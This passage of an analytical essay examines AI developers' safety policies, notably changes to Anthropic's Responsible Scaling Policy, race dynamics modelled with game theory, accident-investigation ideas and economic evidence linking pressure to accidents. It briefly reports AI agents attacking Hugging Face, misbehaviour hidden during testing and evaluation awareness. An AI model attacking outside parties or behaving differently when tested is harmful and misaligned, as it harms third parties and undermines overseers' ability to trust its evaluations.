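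Anthropic then extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Amending a rule after falling short of it can fix a bad rule or merely approve the drift. Outsiders can tell which only by checking whether the new rule still serves the original's purpose. Informal estimates may be the best anyone can do, but they give less protection than the fixed margin was meant to provide.

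These four items are not evidence that Anthropic's practice was drifting, since one review cannot show a trend. They also come from the company itself, and an outside auditor might have found more or judged the missing techniques more severely.

### Changing the rule because of competitors

GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes the company's commitments to delay depend on competitors. Those delay commitments cover "highly capable"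 models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
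| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay if the race is close and one rival is careless, yet competitive pressure is likely to be strongest then. It is also quite likely that at least one rival will be careless. If Anthropic had four rivals, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 41 per cent. Even if all four did, Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each.

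In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free under the new policy to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The July 2026 version still includes Anthropic's appendix on competitors. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing its own risks with those of rivals, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

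OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

Neither amendment is practical drift in Snook's sense, because each company changed the text openly and anyone can compare the versions. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider its change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is unusually direct evidence that competitive pressure weakened a safety rule, although it does not show that the change made a particular model less safe.

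A safety limit can migrate even when it is revised honestly. Anthropic published what it changed and why, and the limit still moved in the direction Rasmussen would predict. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argues that the original promise was written as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated that it depended on what others did if that had always been the case. The commenter is right that this is a major change, because a promise to stop matters most when rivals do not stop.

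Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change with experience, and that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace of development. It adds that the policy had not yet required such a pause. The timing counts in its favour, because it changed the rule before the rule had blocked a launch, but this also means nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

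The full history of amendments is a better test of migration than any single amendment. Since 2023 Anthropic has dropped the fixed margin, the commitment to define tests for the next level in advance, and the promise to pause. It has also excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. Meanwhile, it has added thresholds for AI research and weapons development, regular public risk reports, and outside review of some of those reports. Broadly, it has weakened the rules about when to stop while strengthening those about what to disclose. Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of the earlier changes, so competition cannot explain the whole pattern. If it later weakens the disclosure rules when they become burdensome, the case for migration will be much stronger.

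GovAI notes that these safety frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A legislator who still assumes that a developer would pause is in much the same position as the F-15 pilots, who had not heard about the exemption.

### How to find out whether teams have drifted apart

Outsiders can compare versions of a policy, but they have much less evidence about how a company's staff work in practice. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously and the board receives quarterly updates. But the company says only that it "may" tell the public about a breach, even a confirmed one that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. A developer could pass this review while its testing and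 monitoring teams held mistaken beliefs about each other's work.

An investigator could look for such beliefs by asking each team what it relies on another team to do, then watching that other team. This would have worked on the AWACS. After the shootdown, the controller who had heard that the helicopters were bound for "Lima" had to search the aircraft for the card that explained the name. At a later court-martial, defence lawyers could not find any crew member at the AWACS home base who could testify to having used the system. At an AI developer, the investigator could ask the people who approve deployments which version of a model the monitors were last tested on, then ask the monitoring team the same question.

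Auditing teams one at a time can hide how rarely they all follow the procedure together. If five teams each independently follow the written procedure on 90 per cent of days, each team's audit would show 90 per cent compliance, but all five would follow it together on only 59 per cent of days. The lower figure matters in an emergency that needs all five. Unannounced drills involving every team would measure it directly, including the effect of any correlated drift of the kind that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

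Other signs are easier to collect. An auditor can look for two versions of the same instruction, exceptions that only one side knows about, and unwritten routines that new staff learn from colleagues. Complaints between teams are especially useful. In October 1993, six months before the shootdown, the helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. They also asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, and received new radios after the accident.

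## Local rationality: why a risky deployment can make sense to those who decide it

The lead F-15 pilot's decision to fire on the Black Hawks was disastrous, but it followed from what others had told him. Safety researchers call this local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. The principle is harder to apply to people who suspect a danger and go ahead anyway, as the leaders of an AI developer might if they expected a rival to release a similar system.

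### Error as a symptom

Local rationality is central to what Dekker calls the "new view" of human error. In this view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the organisation, and investigators have to explain why it happened. The old view holds that systems are basically safe and unreliable people make them dangerous. Investigators can therefore stop once they have found who made the mistake, and managers respond with retraining, stricter rules or dismissal. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by David Woods, Richard Cook and colleagues, shares Dekker's approach and sorts the influences on a decision into knowledge, attention and conflicting goals.

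Explaining a decision is different from excusing it. An investigator can establish why a manager set a warning aside and still conclude that the manager should have acted on it. Supporters of the new view want the explanation first, because people tend to stop investigating once they have assigned blame.

To reconstruct a decision, the investigator puts the events in order, divides them into episodes and works out what people could see during each one. Dekker distinguishes information that existed somewhere in the organisation from information that the person noticed. Suppose a developer's leaders approved a launch after reading a one-page summary of a 200-page test report. If the summary left out the evidence of misalignment, the investigator should find out who wrote it and why. If the summary included the evidence, but the meeting record shows that the leaders spent five minutes on it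 and an hour on a rival's launch date, their attention and goals explain the decision better than what they knew.

Reason recommends a substitution test, which he credits to the psychologist Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience, and asks whether the replacement would probably have acted differently with the same information. If not, blaming the individual will achieve little, because the next person in the job would probably do the same. The AWACS controllers would do well on this test, because experienced colleagues shared their confusion about the helicopters.

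Whether peers would have made the same decision as the head of an AI company depends on who counts as a peer. The heads of rival companies face the same competition, so they might approve almost any release it made attractive, while the director of a nuclear plant might not. Resignations can also distort this test. If 4 of 10 senior staff would have delayed a launch and 3 of those 4 resign, the share who would have gone ahead rises from 60 to 86 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

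### A choice between two developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show how a developer's belief about its rivals makes a risky release look sensible. Suppose two developers each have a new system they do not fully trust, and each can release it now or wait for more safety work. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

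| Developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two developers each choose whether to release a system or wait. If the rival waits, a developer gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases, the developer gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is therefore better for each developer, whatever the other does, but if both release, they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would have had by both waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

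In the table, a developer gains one point by releasing whether its rival releases or waits, so a developer with these payoffs would release even if it were certain that its rival would wait. The common justification "They will release anyway" can be the deciding reason only for a developer that would prefer to wait if its rival did.

### When both would suffer from a catastrophe

A large enough shared danger can create that preference. Suppose a single release brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each developer would lose 20 points. If both developers release and the risks from their systems are independent, the total risk rises to 19 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent if the same flaw would cause the same catastrophe whether one system or both were in use.

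| Developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases, independent risks | Rival releases, same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Release | 2 | −1.8 | 0 |

If the risks are independent, waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If both systems have the same flaw, each developer should wait if the other waits and release if the other releases. Its decision then depends on whether it trusts its rival to wait, and with these numbers it should release if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to release.

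A release gains one point, so it is worthwhile only if the risk it adds, multiplied by the loss, is less than one. If the loss is 20 points, the release must add less than 5 percentage points of risk.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the pessimistic conclusion that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter developers. His model assumes that a race is already under way and that the winner takes almost everything. It also assumes that waiting does not protect a developer, because each side expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. The danger therefore counts equally against going ahead and against waiting, so it does not affect the choice between them.

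A developer with specific evidence against its own model cannot easily rely on this argument, because that evidence suggests that releasing the model would itself add risk. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter companies from accelerating. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training for a little over two weeks amid alarming incidents involving its agents, before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pause shows that a warning can briefly slow a developer, but it was too short to refute Tan's prediction.

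*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and when the danger is high, only restraint is.

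Racing can be rational for two companies even at a level of risk that others would find unacceptable. In the simplest version of the model, the disaster rate does not depend on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety. Two evenly matched firms then do better by pacing themselves only if this rate exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If profits grew at 40 per cent a year with racing and 20 per cent with pacing, the disaster rate would have to be above 20 per cent a year. These firms count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about losses to society would restrain themselves sooner.

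Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states and find that racing is most tempting when they are nearly level. If one state has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among individuals. Pairs of anonymous players acted as rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development for about ten rounds. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, though they had much less to lose than real executives.

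Developers may also disagree about whether a system is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is likely even among those trying to act responsibly. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did. The others would then face a rival that was releasing a dangerous system.

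### When the rival responds, or a rule binds both

In the reasoning so far, each developer has treated its rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponents race.

In the first table, without the catastrophe, waiting is better if the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to copy what the developer does. If m is that probability, waiting is worth 3m + 1(1 − m) on average and releasing is worth 2m + 4(1 − m). The rival must be responding to the developer, so it has to be able to see the developer's choice before making its own.

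Restraint is easier to sustain when developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they agree to wait, and each will release in every later round if the other breaks the agreement. Each does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least 50 per cent. If a rival notices a breach one round late, the developer that broke the agreement gets 4 points for an extra round, and the required chance rises to about 71 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, as AI developers do when they use a new model internally before releasing it.

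A rule that binds both developers can make waiting the better choice even if they don't trust each other. In the first table, a penalty of more than one point for releasing early does this in both columns. If a regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to exceed four points. A rule that binds only one developer would leave that developer with 1 point while its rival earned 4, which helps explain why an executive might support regulation of the whole industry and still refuse to slow down alone.

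### What leaders and staff have said

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders, so people with power over releases described the same pressure as their staff.

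The letter is useful evidence of how they reason, but it doesn't commit any company to anything. AI companies also have an interest in attributing their speed to competition, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The claim is more credible because Anthropic had already made its commitments to delay depend on competitors in February.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also wrote that building too fast is reckless, but that not building may leave AI to authoritarian governments.

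Amodei's proposals follow the logic of the two-developer example. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, but he made limits on the pace of progress depend on coordination with other companies and governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage was evidently one of his goals, and an investigator would need to know how much safety he would give up for it.

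OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". The day after agreeing, Altman wrote that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start building public confidence in their safety. His statement weakens the claim that companies can do nothing alone, although he did not offer to slow down while rivals continued.

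Developers give up little by expressing such agreement, but it may still matter if they would wait once they trusted one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. In January, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had said that others would go ahead regardless. The September replies suggest that his rivals had become more willing to slow down, or that he had underestimated their willingness.

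Critics see other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial pressure but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect large companies from newcomers.

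These criticisms do not show that Amodei was insincere. A chief executive who feared a disaster could have written his essay, and so could one who wanted protection from newcomers, so the essay alone is weak evidence of which motive was stronger. Decisions that reduced Anthropic's revenue or its lead would be better evidence.

Two former Anthropic employees described the industry less favorably. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after warning that companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and that Jon Benton said they were "underinvesting in safety". Former employees may want to justify leaving or to attract attention, but people who resign from a leading company usually give up a lot, which makes their concern more credible. Their departures also show that people with similar information did not all respond in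 the same way. But neither was in charge of releases, so it is unclear what they would have done as chief executive.

Public statements reveal much less about what leaders were paying attention to than about their goals and beliefs. They do not record which test results a leader read before a particular launch, or what else the leader had to settle that day. The people who make these statements also know that regulators, investors and future employees will read them.

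### When the danger was suspected in advance

The F-15 pilots had only minutes to identify the helicopters and did not realize they had misidentified them. Executives deciding whether to launch an AI system usually have days or weeks. They can order more tests, ask for outside advice or postpone the launch. If they already suspect misalignment, ignorance cannot fully explain a decision to launch.

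Supporters of the new view can reply that suspicion is common in any difficult project, that most warnings are not followed by an accident, and that the important one stands out in hindsight. This reply is strong when the warning was one vague concern among fifty. It is much weaker when engineers had documented the evidence and presented it to the leaders as a reason not to launch, because that warning stood out before anyone knew the outcome.

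A decision can also make sense to the people who make it and be unacceptable to those who bear the risk. The pilots gained nothing by shooting down friendly helicopters, but a developer's leaders may gain money and influence from a release while much of the possible harm falls on people who had no say. Explaining how the leaders weighed that risk through local rationality does not justify imposing it on others.

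Leaders who feel competitive pressure also help create it. In the two-developer example, each developer fears waiting alone only because of what the other might do. If five developers competed equally, each would account for a quarter of the competition that any other faced, while one of 200 equal ferry companies would account for about half a per cent. An AI executive can therefore do more than most managers to reduce the pressure on everyone else.

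In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he defended a "Race to the Top", in which a company's success encourages rivals to copy its safety practices. He gave the example of recruits who tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws others into the capabilities race as well as the safety race, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low. Whether the strategy reduces risk depends on whether the spread of safety practices outweighs the acceleration, and neither writer measures either effect.

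An investigator following the new view would rightly ask why each company began to race. The answer can become circular, with each company racing because the other is. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows how much each company should have done to slow the race.

The remaining worry is that explaining why a decision made sense to the people who made it will erode accountability. In *Just Culture* (2007), Dekker replies that people can be held accountable without being punished if they have to give a full account of what happened and help prevent it from happening again. Punishment may also discourage staff from reporting mistakes, so that managers learn less about the hazard. Reason took a firmer position, opposing both routine blame and a blanket amnesty, and wanted organisations to agree on a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

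Dekker's reply works well for an engineer who reports having given a model too much access, because the company learns about a weakness it might otherwise have missed. It works less well for executives who already have the warning and control who else hears about it. The company may learn nothing new by being lenient with them, and they may have no superior who can make them explain their decision. A board could require its executives to write down, before each launch, the evidence of misalignment, what they expect rivals to do and what they would do if rivals waited. Executives who wrote that they would release even if rivals waited could not later claim that rivals had forced them to.

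## Does economic pressure cause accidents? Evidence from other industries

An executive who says that rivals forced a risky release is making a causal claim. Rasmussen, Reason and Leveson make a similar claim when they attribute accidents to economic pressure, but most of their evidence comes from accident investigations. Economists have instead compared accident and injury rates across many companies and years.

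People often fail to distinguish between four explanations of how economic pressure leads to accidents: a shortage of money, competition between companies, deadlines, and the incentives of managers. These can occur separately. For example, a rich company may have fierce rivals, and a government agency with no rivals may have a tight deadline.

### What accident investigations cannot show

Perrow complained that investigators examine only the systems that failed. This selection can make pressure look like the cause whether or not it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 companies are under heavy pressure. Even if pressure had no effect on accidents, we would expect about 90% of the companies that had one to be under heavy pressure.

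| | Accidents among the 900 under pressure | Accidents among the other 100 | Share of accidents with pressure behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure makes no difference | 18 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 90% |
| Pressure triples the risk | 27 (3%) | 1 (1%) | 96% |

Investigators would find pressure behind nearly every accident in either case. They could not tell the two cases apart even without hindsight bias, because they would need information about companies they never visit.

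Comparisons between companies can't easily show whether financial pressure causes accidents. Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety. Accidents are also expensive, so they can cause financial trouble as well as result from it. The more convincing studies compare a company with itself at different times, or use changes in pressure that the company did not cause.

### Companies that are short of money

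Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. They had almost 1,000 accidents, defined as events involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin prevents the cost of an accident from distorting the comparison. She also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

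In Rose's sample, an airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher than another's, a typical difference, had about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures. The result is uncertain, because her standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 14 per cent fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which counts against the theory that profits and safety are linked only because good managers produce both.

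The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect among the six largest, although her estimates were too imprecise to establish that large and small airlines differed. She suggests large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or the aviation regulator may watch them more closely.

Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, a margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records. Airlines reported only 1 to 5 per cent as many incidents on international flights as would be expected on comparable domestic flights, and Rose thinks they probably left many unreported.

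Workplace injuries show a similar pattern. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or unexpectedly lost cash, and fell when they unexpectedly gained it. They used several methods to test whether the relationship was causal. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so economising on safety may not have benefited their owners.

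When a company breaks a covenant, a condition in a loan agreement, the lender gains more power over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for ordinary employees got worse after such breaches, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demanded. Earlier research had focused on the benefits of monitoring by lenders.

### When output becomes more valuable

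*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that injury rates and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased substantially when world metal prices rose. These prices are useful for testing how good times affect safety because they change for reasons that have little to do with safety at any one mine. The results suggest that a shortage of money is not the whole explanation for accidents, since mines should then have become safer when prices rose.

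A price rise gives a mine more money, which it could spend on safety, but it makes every hour of lost production more expensive. Charles and colleagues also looked at changes that brought in cash without making output more valuable, and found that injuries fell after them. Extra money therefore helped, but when prices rose, the higher value of uninterrupted production usually had the larger effect.

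An AI developer with plenty of investors and rapidly growing sales is more like a mine in a boom than a struggling airline. Its wealth is weak reassurance because, although it can afford more safety testing, each week of testing also costs it more in lost sales.

### Managers who are close to a target

Stock-market analysts publish profit forecasts for companies, and managers try hard not to fall short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that met or just beat the forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. They explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that their data came from the American workplace safety regulator and covered injuries serious enough to need medical attention or time off work.

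*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017) reports that injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher when companies met or just beat earnings forecasts. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 companies. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured when companies met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 otherwise.

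Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Injury rates were lower at companies that beat the forecast by a wide margin. This pattern fits managers who could see that a little more output or a little less spending would be enough to meet the forecast. It fits less well with a surge in orders, which could also raise both profits and injuries but should carry many companies well past the forecast.

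Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in the accident records of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU's summary of the study, airlines were safest when their financial performance was much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent that performance was above or below the airline's profit goal, an accident was about 7 per cent less likely. This seems to conflict with Rose's finding that low profits go with more accidents. Both could be right, since the studies cover different periods and measure performance differently, but together they do not support a simple rule that less profitable airlines are more dangerous.

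Scrutiny from stock analysts can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight was weak or few workers in the industry belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls with more analysts. An AI developer that goes public should therefore expect more scrutiny as well as new targets.

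None of these studies measures deadlines directly. Profit forecasts have dates attached, but that doesn't show that the dates cause injuries, and the mining study concerns the value of output rather than its timing. The claim that deadlines cause accidents still rests mainly on cases such as NASA's Helios aircraft, whose investigators could not quantify the influence of schedule pressure. This lack of direct evidence matters for AI, where people often complain about release dates.

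### Customers who want a lenient test

The most detailed evidence on competition concerns cheating rather than accidents. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Motorists whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

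About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Since only about 7 in 100 cars failed, each additional rival led to passes for roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues checked where the effect appeared.

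| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | None detectable |
| Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

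The difference between older and newer cars is hard to explain without cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but some of the computer's checks then show as incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. The rules let older cars pass with two incomplete checks and newer ones with only one, so the trick was easier on older cars. Competition raised the pass rate for those older cars at garages that had customers to lose.

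New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, including at least one at every site, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Cheating still persisted, perhaps because a fraudulent pass leaves much the same record as an honest one and the motorist has no reason to complain.

Carmakers seem to respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers' actual emissions with how much competition they faced, and found more cheating where competition was fierce. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built in a form of evaluation awareness by fitting devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran, which made laboratory results misleading.

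### Industries that became more competitive without becoming less safe

The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines entered the market. Rose notes in a review of the subject that many people feared the good safety record of American jet airlines had depended on the old controls. Her 1990 study looked for an increase in accident risk after deregulation and did not find one. Accident rates fell substantially over the whole period.

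This does not prove that competition was harmless, because aircraft and air traffic control were also improving. Accidents might have fallen faster if fares had stayed regulated, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Still, competition did not produce an obvious deterioration in safety. Rose's link between profits and accidents does not contradict this, because deregulation could make some airlines poorer and others richer.

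Nuclear power allows a better comparison, because only about half of American reactors moved into competitive electricity markets. Their owners, mostly price-regulated utilities, sold them to companies that had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

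Safety did not get worse after the sales, and may have improved. In her summary of the work, Hausman reports fewer unplanned changes in power that signalled a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The reactors also produced much more electricity. Her explanation is that an operating reactor was very profitable in a competitive market, so its owners had a stronger reason than utilities with guaranteed prices to avoid any incident that might lead to a long shutdown.

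Later work weakened the claim that safety improved. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute is over whether competition made reactors safer, and neither side reports that it made them more dangerous.

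Both sides rely on minor events, however. Suppose a severe reactor accident happens once in 10,000 years of operation. Fifty reactors would then have one every 200 years on average, or every 100 years if the risk doubled. No study of a decade or two could detect such a change. Hausman assumes that minor events and the risk of disaster rise and fall together, but they may not if owners concentrate on the faults that interrupt production.

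### Near misses that encourage risk

Experiments suggest that experience can encourage a company to keep taking too many risks. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a manager who had made questionable decisions on a space mission. The mission ended in success, failure or a near miss, where only luck prevented harm. People judged the manager much more favourably after a near miss than after a failure, although the decisions were the same.

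In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who learned that earlier drives in such conditions had caused no damage were more willing to go ahead, even though everyone received the same estimate of the danger.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have a reliable estimate of the danger, so they can reasonably lower their estimate a little after several safe journeys. The experiments also involved no real losses or economic pressure. They support one step in Reason's account of how organisations become careless during periods without accidents, but they do not show how often this leads to an accident.

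### When competition is compatible with safety

Garages, airlines and nuclear plants all faced competition, but the results differed. Four conditions could explain why, although no study has compared many industries to find out which matters most.

An airliner crash is impossible to hide, unlike the extra pollution from one car. This visibility may matter more because it brings investigators and regulators than because it leads customers to choose safer airlines. The economist Savage points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that the main airlines offer similar levels of it.

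Users notice some AI failures, but misbehaviour during a developer's testing or internal use can stay hidden. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

A company that is liable for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of what the company owns. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examines an American law that required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million in financial protection. Hausman still considers a plant's own incentives inadequate, because a severe accident could cost far more than its owner would pay. AI developers' incentives are inadequate for the same reason if a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. The prospect of paying gives developers a better incentive to prevent ordinary harms, such as the deletion of a customer's files.

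Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe reactor, and she warns that her result might not hold under weaker rules. The quality of inspection matters too. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the American nuclear regulator tended to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience had a small but measurable effect, raising scores in staff emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

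The nuclear industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose reports Reason used. The Institute monitors plants comprehensively and gives them strong incentives to reduce risk, and Wolak and Taylor partly credit it for nuclear power's relative success in managing risk. AI developers have some legal duties to assess risks and report incidents, but no regulator with a comparable record of inspecting their work and stopping it. They also have considerable influence over who examines them and on what terms. For example, OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation of its agents. An evaluator who depends on being invited back is in a similar position to a garage that depends on motorists returning.

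**Costly shutdowns.** A reactor owner loses money as soon as the reactor stops, so preventing faults that would stop it is usually cheaper. AI developers also lose revenue and time when they pause, but in most cases they decide for themselves whether a problem justifies a pause, so these losses can discourage them from pausing at all. The losses encourage safety only if the problem will stop the system anyway, or if somebody else can order a stop.

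Hausman adds that an owner may neglect repairs when a plant is about to close, because it has no future profits to protect. An AI developer that believes it will fail unless it releases its next system quickly has much less future profit to protect than one that expects to lead the market for years, even if it has billions of dollars in the bank.

### How strong a causal claim the evidence allows

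The evidence is good enough to conclude that economic pressure causes some workplace injuries. The mining study is especially persuasive because mines do not set world prices. Studies using other methods found effects in the same direction. The evidence also supports the claim that competition can make a safety check less reliable when customers want a lenient result and outsiders cannot easily tell that they got one. But the airline and nuclear records give no sign that competition damages safety everywhere.

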